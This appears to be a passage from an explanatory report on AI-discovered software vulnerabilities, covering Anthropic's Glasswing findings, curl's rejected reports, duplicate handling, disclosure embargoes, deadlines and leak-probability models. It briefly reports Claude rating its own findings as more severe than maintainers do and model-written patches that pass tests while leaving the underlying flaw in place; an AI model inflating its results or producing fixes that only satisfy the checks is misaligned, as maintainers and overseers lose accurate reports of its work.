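The results look very different for curl, a data transfer tool that many programs use. In May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, checked five findings from Mythos Preview. Three were false, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a low-severity vulnerability. By November curl had received 45 more reports from Anthropic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 34 that curl had published. The project had rejected 19 of these, confirmed six as low severity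 and left nine undecided.

So curl rejected about three-quarters of the reports it had ruled on, while the security firms rejected 6%. Curl's 25 decisions are too few to overturn a rate drawn from 6,376, and its code is unusually well examined, so there are fewer real flaws left to find. The two figures also measure different things. VulnCheck connects the curl reports with OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic opened on October 8 that sends findings directly to open-source projects that sign up. Nobody at Anthropic or the security firms reviews them first.

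Anthropic built its opt-in service for finding vulnerabilities in open-source software because its reviewers could not keep up. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more than 29,000 candidates, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Unreviewed reports were common even before the launch. Of the 1,596 reports Anthropic had sent by May, 1,129 were unreviewed, sometimes because maintainers asked for everything at once. In November, the figure was 3,225 of 5,087, or 63%. *OSS Scanner* (Cornelißen, 2026) concludes that Anthropic has solved a problem of its own, and that whether it has also solved the maintainers' problem depends on how much time they have. Anthropic recommends the service only for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

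### Removing a lab's own duplicates

AI systems that search the same code many times tend to find the same flaw many times. The usual first step is to group crashes by where they occur in the code, which is quick but often wrong. One finding on Anthropic's dashboard, for the remote-desktop software FreeRDP, lists its location as a file in the tool that catches memory errors, not in FreeRDP. Many different bugs could trigger an alarm at that line, and grouping by location would treat them as one. It can also count one bug as several, because a single missing check can cause crashes in several places.

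Grouping crashes by the fix that stops them is more reliable. An engineer fixes one crash and reruns the other inputs, and those that no longer crash the program probably triggered the same flaw. Because this requires a fix, it is too slow for tens of thousands of candidates.

Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings that it has reported or plans to report, shows that checks can miss many problems. VulnCheck found two entries marked as duplicates in early September and more than 1,600 by November 2. Anthropic had discovered that many findings it had already sent to maintainers repeated others of its own, so its total of reported flaws fell between October and November. It had also withdrawn 419 entries, although it replaced some of those with corrected versions. Together, duplicates and withdrawals made up 28% of the 7,349 entries.

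Anthropic counts a duplicate report of a genuine flaw as a true positive, so its confirmed rate could rise from 91.4% in September to 94.2% in November even as duplicates piled up. The rate is accurate by that definition, but a second report of the same flaw is as useless to a maintainer as a false one.

### When two labs find the same flaw

Duplicates are harder to detect when they come from different companies. If Anthropic and OpenAI both found the invented flaw, each would spend days checking it and might write its own exploit, and they could unknowingly plan different publication dates. Separate finders have already reported the same flaw, as with an OpenSSL vulnerability that VulnCheck described in June. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reviewed the ledger in September and found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported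 them.

Labs could exchange hashes to compare findings without describing them. A hash is a fixed-length string calculated from a document. The same document always gives the same string, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody can recover the document from the string. Anthropic publishes a hash for each entry in its ledger so outsiders can later check that it had the finding on the date it claims.

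Those hashes would not show whether another lab had found the same flaw, because each covers Anthropic's own identifier, title, time of discovery, description, steps for reproducing the flaw and other details. Another lab's document about the same flaw would differ in these details, so its hash would differ too.

The labs could instead agree to hash a short standard description, such as the project, the function and the type of flaw. Two reports on the same flaw might then match, but a rival could also guess the contents. If a library has 8,000 functions and the labs recognize 25 types of flaw, only 200,000 descriptions are possible. A rival with a laptop could hash them all in about a second, find the match and learn where the unfixed flaw is. Anthropic's long documents are hard to guess because they contain so much detail, but that detail also prevents two reports on the same flaw from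 matching.

A cryptographic method called private set intersection guards against this guessing. Each lab turns each of its short descriptions into a number, *h*. Lab A chooses a secret number *a* and sends Lab B *h*ᵃ for each of its findings, keeping only the remainder after division by a very large prime. Lab B raises what it receives to the power of its own secret number *b* and sends back the results. It also sends *h*ᵇ for each of its own findings, which A raises to the power *a*. Because (*h*ᵃ)ᵇ equals (*h*ᵇ)ᵃ, a flaw on both lists produces the same number, and A can see the match. With a suitable prime, nobody knows a practical way to work out *a* from *h*ᵃ, so B can't test guesses against A's list.

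A dishonest lab could still enter its guesses as if they were findings. If it submitted all 200,000 descriptions, every flaw on its rival's list would match. The labs could limit the number of entries, or have a coordinator such as CERT/CC confirm that each one has a working exploit. But a coordinator that has seen all the exploits could compare them itself, so the cryptography would add little.

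Differences in wording are a problem for any of these methods, because two labs may reasonably describe the same flaw differently. One may place it in the function that reads the length and the other in the function that copies the bytes.

For open-source software, a simpler solution is for both labs to report quickly to the maintainers, who can write one patch, test both exploits against it and tell the labs about each other. The maintainers have to read an extra report, and this solution doesn't cover flaws that a lab has confirmed but not yet reported. In May, Anthropic had 827 such flaws that it rated high or critical.

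Comparing lists would also help the labs estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose lab A has found 100 flaws in a program, lab B has found 80, and 20 are on both lists. B found a fifth of A's flaws. If it also found a fifth of all the flaws, there are 400 in total, and the two labs together have found 160 of them. Models trained in similar ways probably notice the same flaws, so the true total would be higher. A large overlap also suggests that criminals with a comparable model may have found the same flaws, which is a reason to keep the embargo short.

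### Rating severity

Claude tends to rate its findings as more dangerous than people do. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and they agreed with that rating for 62.4%. In September Garrity compared ratings for findings that both Claude and the project's maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two grades, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. Maintainers usually rate a flaw when they publish a notice about it, so the comparison mostly leaves out reports they rejected, and the real gap may be wider.

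The ratings may differ because each side has different information. A model given one function can detect that an overflow lets an attacker run code, but may not have the information that the feature is off by default or that hardly anybody uses it. Garrity suspects that a more careful prompt, written by a specialist in rating flaws, would help. Rating errors matter because the ratings determine who drops other work. If nine in ten reports are labeled urgent, a maintainer learns little from the label and has to read them all.

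Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on September 30, examines whether the flaws AI finds are more dangerous than others, using statistics on disclosed and exploited flaws and the types of flaw that AI tools find. Greig reported that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that half of the AI-discovered flaws allow remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on somebody else's machine over a network. Google's researchers found this more common among AI-discovered flaws than among others.

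Part of the explanation may be where people use the tools. Nearly half of the CVEs on Anthropic's dashboard are out-of-bounds writes, the same kind of error as the unchecked length in the invented library. These errors can often be turned into code execution, and they suit AI systems because a crash immediately reveals the error. Researchers can count a flaw as AI-found only if somebody has disclosed that AI found it, so such a study may miss many.

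Attackers have so far used few of these flaws. VulnCheck attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic and knows of attacks using two of them, or 0.45%, which is lower than the 1.3% in Garrity's earlier sample of AI-found flaws. Two cases are too few for much of a comparison, and attackers have had little time with the newest flaws. VulnCheck's and Google's results can both be right, because Google's concerns what a flaw would allow rather than what attackers have done. Maintainers need both kinds of information to decide which flaws to fix urgently.

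### Finding every affected product

Once a flaw is confirmed, the finder has to learn which versions and products contain it. For the invented flaw, an engineer can search the library's version history for the change that added the unchecked line, then run the exploit against each release since. Copies take more work to find, because the device maker that took the code four years ago may have renamed the function and changed the lines around it. Some companies keep a software bill of materials, a list of the components in each product, but a programmer who copied one function may never have added the library to the list.

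Anthropic found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an exploit for it that would let an attacker forge certificates, which browsers use to check that a bank's website really belongs to the bank. wolfSSL's maintainers have released a patch, but every company that built the library into a product still has to ship it. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the original project releases a fix, even if those companies haven't shipped it.

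The same mistake can also turn up in unrelated code, for instance when several teams misread the same technical standard. A lab can have its model search all public code for similar mistakes, but it has to ask competitors about their private code, and a precise question reveals most of the flaw.

### Drafting the fix

Attaching a patch to a report saves the maintainer work if the patch is good, but a bad patch can be worse than none. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on repairing six serious and complicated flaws. Depending on the run, the model had one attempt, could revise after an automatic check, or explored freely. The researchers also varied the instructions and the accuracy of the information in them. A patch succeeded only if it blocked every known way to exploit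 the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did.

Both models had a low success rate. They often blocked only some of the routes to the flaw. In the invented library, such a patch might reject long greetings where the server first receives them but not in the second function that copies the same field. The models also often added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. Some patches changed the program's behavior in ways that were easy to miss. The researchers picked six hard cases, so the results are weak evidence about one-line fixes, and both companies have since released stronger models.

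Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic says this was faster than open-source patching because the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

Patches are central to OpenAI's and Google's programs. OpenAI's Project Daybreak includes Patch the Planet, and the security firm Trail of Bits publishes a list of issues from that effort, with the affected project, severity and proposed fix for each. Google has an agent, Big Sleep, that looks for flaws and a tool, CodeMender, that writes patches, and it was expanding the use of both in May, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A maintainer still has to check each proposed fix, and the failures that Mierczuk and colleagues describe are hard to spot because the patches pass the tests.

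### Deciding what to send first

Anthropic sends critical and high-severity findings first and takes into account how many reports a project is already getting. Severity is a poor guide by itself because, as OpenSSL's maintainers object, a score can leave out how widely people use the software. The maintainers' capacity also matters, because an unread report protects nobody and adds another copy of the flaw's details that could leak. In May several maintainers told Anthropic they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average.

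Between early October and November 2, Anthropic's list of candidates grew by almost 9,000, while the outside firms reviewed only a few hundred. Even many more reviewers would not close that gap, so either models will do more of the checking or most candidates will wait.

VulnCheck considers the results a failure. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on November 2 the firm counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Only 15 of the fixes had appeared since early September. Anthropic had not responded to the magazine's request for comment before publication.

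The count of 217 is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 patched flaws, of which the ledger marks 217 as fixed. The dashboard figure includes patches from maintainers who never answered the report. It was 421 in September, so by that measure maintainers fixed about 200 more flaws in two months, not 15. VulnCheck's tally of 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic also suggests that the ledger is out of date. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its sharp tone but doesn't make its figures wrong. Anthropic has let two public counts of the same thing disagree for months.

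Even the higher figure is only 12% of the flaws reported. In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most maintainers were still within the 90 days it allows them, some patch flaws without announcing it, and the reports were adding to an already overloaded system. The first reason is weaker now that more than five months have passed. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 reports Anthropic had made by May 22, most of those reports would still be open, unless it has since removed several hundred as duplicates.

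Cornelißen runs a much smaller search for flaws in open-source software, which checks each finding and produces a reproducible demonstration before reporting it. It has sent 120 findings to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the findings. Cornelißen reports that figure himself, and 120 reports are easier to manage than 5,087, but the result suggests that maintainers fix flaws when the reports are few and sound. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* objects that Anthropic withholds the details that would let outsiders judge its findings. Publishing them would tell attackers about thousands of unfixed flaws, so outsiders will have to wait for the patches.

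Some maintainers have changed their reporting rules rather than wait for better reports. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, because it was receiving so many. Anyone, including attackers, can read these reports as soon as they are filed.

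## Deciding whom to tell and how long to keep the secret

Once engineers have confirmed a flaw, the finder has to decide which vendors to tell before the public, in what order, and how long everyone should keep it secret. The hypothetical flaw in the encryption library exists in thousands of products, and nobody has a complete list of them.

### Finding the vendors

The finder first has to work out who will write the fix. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* (CVD stands for coordinated vulnerability disclosure) describes two kinds of supply chain. In a vertical chain, one vendor writes the fix and everyone downstream builds it into their own products, as with the invented library. In a horizontal chain, several vendors have made the same mistake in code they wrote separately, often because they followed the same faulty specification or copied the same textbook example. Each of them has to write its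 own fix. CERT/CC still counts a 2002 horizontal case, in a protocol for managing network equipment, among the most complex it has coordinated.

If the flaw is in a library, the finder can tell the maintainers first and wait to tell most other vendors until a patch exists. But if a protocol is faulty, every vendor that wrote its own version needs to be told at about the same time, because attackers can use the first patch released to learn where to look in the other products.

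The number of vendors can be very large. CERT/CC identified more than 23,000 Android apps that failed to check properly whether they were connected to the right server, and it dealt with thousands of vendors. In 2021 it notified 1,643 vendors about flaws in Log4j, a component that many programs use to log their activity, and it is fairly sure it missed some.

A finder who knows a company's name may still not know whom to write to. In 2016 Ben Stock, Giancarlo Pellegrino and Christian Rossow studied bulk attempts to warn the operators of vulnerable websites and concluded that the main obstacle was finding contact points. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) recommends that vendors publish a security address and, before anything goes wrong, get to know their peers, meaning the companies that build on the same component or implement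 the same technology.

FIRST gives two examples of what happens when information about a shared flaw doesn't reach every affected vendor. In 2001, someone discovered httpoxy, a flaw in the way web servers hand requests to other programs. Others rediscovered it many times, but nobody investigated how widely it had spread until attackers used it in 2016, when it turned out to need 14 separate CVE numbers. Similarly, one program for looking up internet addresses had a defense against forged replies in 1999, but many competing programs lacked it until a researcher demonstrated a practical attack in 2008. Vendors often don't know who their peers are, but FIRST also says that a vendor may withhold information because it sees a competitive advantage in doing so.

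CERT/CC suggests telling deployers early only if they can protect themselves before a fix exists, for example by switching off a feature, or if the flaw affects the systems that deliver the patch. Choosing which deployers to tell is awkward because a cloud company that hears three weeks before its rival can start protecting its systems sooner and use that to attract customers.

### Agreeing on a date

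An embargo works only if vendors accept it before they learn the secret. Under CERT/CC's *Adding Participants to an Embargoed Case*, whoever invites a new vendor proposes the existing embargo and withholds the report until the vendor accepts. For example, a lab might tell a distributor that it knows of a critical flaw in a component the distributor ships, that the embargo ends in two weeks, and that it will send the details if the distributor accepts the embargo.

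CERT/CC advises starting with a small group, because newcomers are more likely to accept terms that others have already agreed to. When members of that group want different end dates for the embargo, they should accept the earliest one and then discuss extending it. If the distributor proposes 14 days, the maintainers 21 and the device maker 45, all three are immediately bound to 14 days, and the device maker can argue for more time while the embargo is in force. If they tried to settle on the best date first, they would have no agreement while they argued.

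Some vendors have a policy of publishing flaws within a fixed time. If a vendor's limit is seven days and the embargo has three weeks to run, CERT/CC suggests the others can wait two weeks before telling it. CERT/CC recommends treating vendors that leak in much the same way, along with vendors that a law obliges to pass flaws to a government the others don't trust. Delaying notice because of such a law can punish a vendor for where it is based, and its customers lose preparation time because of a law that neither they nor the vendor chose.

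Participants usually have no quick legal remedy when someone breaks an embargo, so they rely on reputation. CERT/CC lets them refuse to work again with a party that has broken earlier embargoes, and compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, like the one the banks North and South played over their reports. Writing for the Linux distributor Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that a human process based on trust is still needed even though AI finds flaws quickly.

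The threat of exclusion deters leaks, but it also deters prompt patching. A working group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, noted in a draft that vendors able to patch quickly feel pressure to wait for the slowest one. They fear that the others will leave them out of the next embargo if they protect their own customers early. The more vendors a case involves, the slower the slowest is likely to be. According to NTIA (2015), at least one vendor, the operating-system project OpenBSD, would not wait for embargoes.

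### Exchanging fixes and publishing together

During the embargo, maintainers send their patch to downstream vendors, which adapt it, test it and report problems. FIRST recommends that a security release contain only security fixes, since operators install an update faster when it changes nothing else. It also advises downstream vendors to keep up with the latest upstream release rather than pick out individual security patches. For example, OpenSSL's maintainers fixed one bug in June 2015 but didn't recognize it as a vulnerability until May 2016. Vendors that took the whole release were protected 11 months before those that waited for a CVE number.

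Vendors that ship the same unmodified code should use the same CVE number for a flaw in it, while vendors that made the same mistake independently need their own numbers. When several people find the same flaw, it can mistakenly get more than one number, as happened for a time with Heartbleed, the 2014 OpenSSL flaw, which had two.

Many vendors publish a warning before the patch. FIRST suggests that the warning name the product, the worst possible effect and where the advisory will appear, but not the type of flaw or the code that will change. On April 28, 2016, OpenSSL's maintainers announced that fixes for several high-severity flaws would come out on May 3, which gave operators five days to find their affected machines and schedule staff. FIRST recommends such notices mainly when so many vendors are involved that secrecy is hard to keep. On the release date, the vendors publish their patches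 and advisories together, and operators then install the patches.

### Scoring a case by the order of events

It is hard to judge whether a disclosure was handled well, because when attackers never use a flaw, the reason may be good coordination or luck. CERT/CC has been working on a formal way to judge this as part of Vultron, a protocol that would let different organizations' systems manage a disclosure together. CERT/CC's *The Vultron Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Protocol* describes Vultron as a research project that is "not yet ready for production use", but people can use its method for scoring a case without the software.

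CERT/CC's *CVD Case State Model Introduction* reduces a case to six facts, each of which is either true or not yet true.

| Letter | Fact | In the case of the invented flaw |
|---|---|---|
| V | The vendor knows | The lab has told the library's maintainers |
| F | A fix is ready | The maintainers have a tested patch, even if they haven't released it |
| D | The fix is in place | The bank has updated its servers |
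| P | The public knows | The advisory is out |
| X | An exploit is public | Somebody has posted a working one online |
| A | Somebody has seen attacks | A hospital finds that intruders used the flaw |

Six yes-or-no facts would give 64 combinations, but only 32 are possible, because a vendor can't have a fix for a flaw it doesn't know about and nobody can install a fix that doesn't exist. The same constraints cut the number of orders in which the six events could happen from 720 to 120. CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* reduces this to 70 by assuming that a vendor learns of a flaw either before the public or immediately after, and that a public exploit immediately makes the public aware of the flaw.

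The best order is V, F, D, P, X, A (the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, the fix is deployed, the public learns of the flaw, an exploit is public, attacks occur). The worst is A, X, P, V, F, D, in which attacks reveal the flaw and the vendor hears after everyone else. Six events make 15 pairs, but three of those pairs always come in the same order, so CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* scores a case on the other 12, with one point for each pair in the preferred order. Some of the preferences are not obvious. For example, CERT/CC prefers a public exploit to come before attacks, because an exploit that becomes public only after attacks is one that only the attackers had.

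Almost no ordinary software can score 12, because the fix can be in place before the public knows only if the vendor can install it without its customers' help. A cloud company can do this on its own servers, but the makers of the encryption library depend on operators, who have to know about the patch to install it. CERT/CC's *What Does Success Mean in CVD?* acknowledges that deploying the fix before the public knows is then impossible, and that the best realistic order, V, F, P, D, X, A, scores 11.

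To separate skill from luck, CERT/CC also calculates how often each order of events would occur by chance. Its figures match a process in which every event that could come next is equally likely. The worst order would occur in one case in 12 and the best in one in 384. A fix would be ready before the public knows about the flaw in one case in nine. Luck can't explain a coordinator achieving that in eight cases out of ten.

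The method is awkward to apply to cases with many vendors because each vendor has its own V, F and D, but they all share one P, X and A. If the distributor is ready on the release date and the device maker is not, the same case counts as a success for the distributor and a failure for the device maker. CERT/CC also acknowledges that the score records the order of events, not the time between them. A patch that is ready an hour before the announcement gets the same point as one that vendors have spent a month testing, so the score can't determine how long an embargo should last.

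### Deadlines

Finders set deadlines because a vendor that can postpone publication forever may never fix the flaw. The most influential deadline has been that of Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products. Its *90+30 policy* gives a vendor 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. For example, if the vendor releases a patch on day 47, the team publishes on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes anyway, although a vendor that expects to finish within another 14 days can ask for an extension.

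The 90-day disclosure deadline is being phased out. Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reports that Project Zero will shorten its deadline to 60 days from February 2027 and 30 days from January 2028. On November 16, 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a sharper cut, from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, for flaws Anthropic reports from January 1, 2027. VulnCheck allows more time but is stricter about exceptions, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

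| Finder | Time to fix | Extension | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero, at present | 90 days | 14 days | 7 days |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days (critical and high) or 45 | 14 days | 7 days |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | None | 7 days |

The security project Openwall hosts a private mailing list that Linux distributors share. Its long-standing rules set a much shorter limit, capping embargoes at 14 days and encouraging less than seven. Distributors need less time because they normally learn of a flaw when its fix already exists or nearly does, and only have to package and test it. A finder can therefore give the maintainers most of the time before disclosure and notify the list near the end. The list is only for operating-system distributors, though, so a router maker with its own altered copy of the library learns of the flaw when everyone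 else does.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* makes an exception for findings that reflect a pattern across many projects. The company aims to notify all of those projects before it publishes. *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家's report on changes to the policy, adds that Anthropic will negotiate the schedule when a fix involves critical infrastructure or a change to a technical standard. If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic will now turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. It will also publish full details 30 days after a patch instead of 45, which leaves hospitals and banks less time to install the patch.

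Since July 2025, Project Zero has also tried to warn downstream vendors earlier by announcing, about a week after each report, which vendor received it, which product it concerns and when the 90 days run out. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, explains that upstream vendors often have fixes that the companies shipping to users haven't yet adopted, and that an early notice could prompt those companies to act. He argues that the notice doesn't help attackers because it has no technical details. That was a fair assumption when finding the flaw took a specialist months, but attackers with a model that can search an entire library overnight may need only the library's name.

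### How long a secret lasts

CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* shows how leaks become more likely as more parties learn a secret. If each party has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking it during a case, the chance that nobody does is 99% with 10 parties, 90% with 100 and 37% with 1,000. CERT/CC adds that a long embargo raises the risk whatever the number of parties, but this calculation doesn't account for time or for rediscovery, in which somebody who was never told finds the same flaw.

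A slightly larger model covers both. Let *r* be the chance that somebody rediscovers the flaw on a given day, *n* the number of parties who know, and *q* the chance that any one of them leaks it on a given day. The secret gets through one day if nobody rediscovers it, with probability 1 − *r*, and none of the *n* parties leaks it, with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. When *r* and *q* are small, the product is very close to exp(−(*r* + *nq*)), where exp means the number 2.718… raised to that power. Getting through *t* days in a row has the probability

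exp(−(*r* + *nq*)*t*).

The following numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves. Ten parties know the flaw and each has a 0.05% chance of leaking it on any day, so *nq* is 0.005. In the slow case *r* is 0.001, so somebody rediscovers about three flaws in ten within a year. In the fast case *r* is 0.02, and somebody rediscovers half of them within 35 days.

| Length of embargo | Secret survives, slow rediscovery | Secret survives, fast rediscovery |
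|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 96% | 84% |
| 14 days | 92% | 70% |
| 30 days | 84% | 47% |
| 45 days | 76% | 32% |
| 90 days | 58% | 11% |
| 120 days | 49% | 5% |

A 90-day embargo is risky if others rediscover flaws quickly. In the slow case, it has a 58% chance of ending before anyone else finds the flaw. To have the same chance in the fast case, the parties would have to finish in about 22 days. Anthropic and Project Zero are moving to deadlines that make sense if they believe the rediscovery rate has risen a good deal.

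The model treats every day and every party alike, though they differ in real cases. It also counts any rediscovery as the end of the secret. If another lab finds the flaw and reports it to the same maintainers, the embargo can continue with that lab included, provided the lab's own deadline isn't shorter. If a criminal finds it, the secret is over for practical purposes, even though nobody else may notice for months. The relevant *r* is the rate at which people who would publish or exploit the flaw find it, which researchers can't observe directly.

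### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Before AI systems could find flaws at scale, estimates of rediscovery were low and varied widely. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND studied about 200 exploits for flaws that vendors mostly didn't know about. They estimated that after a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection, which gives an *r* of about 0.00016 a day. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used records of more than 4,300 flaws in products such as the Chrome and Firefox browsers. They estimated that 15 to 20% were rediscovered within a year, for an *r* of roughly 0.0005. For Android alone they found 20% within 90 days, or about 0.0025.

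The two studies measured different things. The RAND collection came from people who kept flaws secret to use them, and who had reason to keep the ones that others would struggle to find. Herr, Schneier and Morris counted repeat reports to vendors from researchers who search popular products. Neither count includes stolen flaws unless the theft comes to light. Rediscovery also depends on the age of the code. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), which examined reports on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, found that people were less likely to rediscover flaws in finished releases than in development versions. People may find the easy flaws first, leaving ones that fewer people can find.

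The slow case in the table, with an *r* of 0.001, falls within the range of these older estimates. The fast case is eight times the Android figure and is a guess about what AI might do. IT之家 reports that Anthropic shortened its deadline because 90 days rested on the assumptions that a flaw could stay private for a long time and that separate researchers rarely found the same one. AI has weakened both assumptions. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) also links the change to a greater chance of rediscovery.

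The 18 flaws that Garrity found already patched when Anthropic reported them give a very rough estimate of *r*. Anthropic's ledger listed about 200 fixed flaws at the time, so if all 18 were among them, somebody else had already fixed about 9% before Anthropic reported them. If the average wait between discovery and report was 30 days, *r* would be about 0.003, and if it was 90 days, *r* would be about 0.001. The sample favors flaws that somebody fixed, which pushes the estimate up, as would any patches that removed a flaw by accident. It also misses everyone who found a flaw and didn't tell the maintainers, which pushes the estimate down.

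The many duplicates among Anthropic's own findings support the same conclusion. This evidence supports a rate above the old estimates for code that people are now searching with AI, but it doesn't establish a rate near 0.02. The case for shorter deadlines doesn't depend on a rate that high. With an *r* of 0.003 and the same ten parties, the secret has a 49% chance of lasting 90 days and a 79% chance of lasting 30 days.

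NTIA's 2015 draft anticipated a more radical conclusion, that keeping any particular flaw secret is worth less effort if flaws are so common that attackers can easily find another just as good. That may hold for an ordinary bug in a program with hundreds of them, but the argument is weak for a critical flaw in an encryption library, where an attacker can't count on finding another that gives access to as many systems.

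### Telling one more vendor

The formula can also help decide whether to tell another party. Suppose the ten parties who know about the library flaw supply 100 million machines between them, and the lab is considering telling a router maker that supplies 2 million more. If the flaw stays secret until publication, the router maker will have a patch ready and its 2 million machines will be safer. If the router maker leaks the flaw, the other 100 million machines will be less safe.

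If rediscovery is slow and the embargo lasts 90 days, telling the router maker as an eleventh party cuts the secret's chance of surviving from 58.3% to 55.7%. On average, that exposes 2.6 million more of the other vendors' machines and protects only about 1.1 million of the router maker's, so the lab should not tell it. With a 14-day embargo, telling the router maker lowers the chance only from 91.9% to 91.3%. That exposes about 0.6 million more of the other vendors' machines on average and protects about 1.8 million of the router maker's, so the lab should tell it.

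In general, a new vendor is worth telling if its machines, as a share of those already covered, exceed exp(*qt*) − 1, which is 4.6% for a 90-day embargo, 1.5% for 30 days and 0.7% for 14. Shorter embargoes therefore make it worthwhile to tell smaller vendors, though they leave less time for patching. Rediscovery doesn't affect the threshold because it reduces the harm and the benefit of telling the vendor in the same proportion. The rule assumes that the vendor can finish its patch before the embargo ends and that all vendors are equally careful. If the router maker were ten times as likely to leak as the others, it would need a share of 7.3% even for 14 days, so a vendor's record of keeping secrets can matter more than its size.

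In the model, the chance of a leak depends on the total number of days that parties hold the secret, and the lab can reduce that total by telling some parties later. Ten parties who know for 90 days make 900 party-days. If two maintainers know for all 90 days and eight distributors for only the last 14, the total is 292. In the slow case, this raises the secret's chance of surviving from 58% to 79%. In the fast case, the chance rises only from 11% to 14%, because rediscovery is then the main danger and only finishing sooner helps much.

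None of this is enough for a case the size of Log4j. If 1,643 vendors each have a 0.05% chance of leaking on a given day, at least one will probably leak within a day. Even if each vendor has only a one in 1,000 chance of leaking over the whole case, as CERT/CC assumes, the secret gets out about 80% of the time. CERT/CC argues that at some point a leak becomes certain and "you might as well go public".

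### How a deadline changes a vendor's behavior

The survival formula takes the length of the embargo as given. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, models how a deadline affects the vendor's decisions. A body such as CERT/CC chooses how long to keep a flaw private, and the vendor chooses when to release its patch. Patching faster is more expensive for the vendor, while patching slower increases its customers' losses because some attackers find the flaw on their own. Since the vendor bears only part of those losses, it usually patches later than would be best for the vendor and its customers combined. The body can correct for this by publishing sooner.

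Invented figures in a simplified version of their model show how. Suppose that a patch finished in *t* days costs the vendor $9 million divided by *t*, so $300,000 for 30 days and $100,000 for 90. Customers lose $10,000 for each day without a patch, and the vendor ends up bearing a ninth of that. Left alone, the vendor would take 90 days, which minimizes its own cost at $200,000. For the vendor and its customers together, the total cost is $1 million at 90 days and $600,000 at 30 days, the lowest possible.

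If the finder will publish on day 30, and losses rise tenfold once attackers have the details, each day's delay after publication costs the vendor about $11,000 and saves it less than $10,000 in development. The vendor therefore ships on day 30. Arora, Telang and Xu likewise found that the best deadline sometimes leads the vendor to release the patch on the day of publication. They also found that giving vendors longer doesn't always produce better patches, and that the deadline can be shorter when users have a workaround, such as switching off the affected feature.

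The same deadline can do harm if the vendor is a group of volunteers. Suppose quick work costs them nine times as much because they can spare only their evenings. The first day of delay past day 30 now saves them about $87,000 and still costs them $11,000, so they miss the deadline and finish around day 85. Attackers have the details for those 55 days, and customers lose about $5.8 million in total. With a 90-day deadline, the volunteers would have finished on day 90 and customers would have lost $900,000. A shared component often has both kinds of vendor, so a deadline that hurries a large company can leave the users of a volunteer project much worse off.

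Maintainers have patched only a small share of the flaws Anthropic has reported, which suggests that many maintainers are closer to the volunteers in this example. Anthropic says maintainers had replied to 3,635 of its 5,087 reports by November 2, 2026. If the same share of new reports goes unanswered, more than a quarter would pass to an outside coordinator after 15 days, and coordinators such as CERT/CC would need many more staff.

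A deadline also works only if vendors expect it to be enforced. A few weeks after the ledger opened in May, VulnCheck counted 10 flaws that Anthropic still hadn't published after its 90-day limit, with 168 more due to pass the limit within a month. Waiting may have been right for the software's users, but it showed maintainers that the date could slip. Anthropic has now given maintainers another 30 days for overdue critical and high-severity flaws. From January 1, 2027, it plans to publish those that remain unfixed, which could reveal hundreds of unfixed flaws to attackers at about the same time.

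## Heartbleed, Spectre and Meltdown as worked cases

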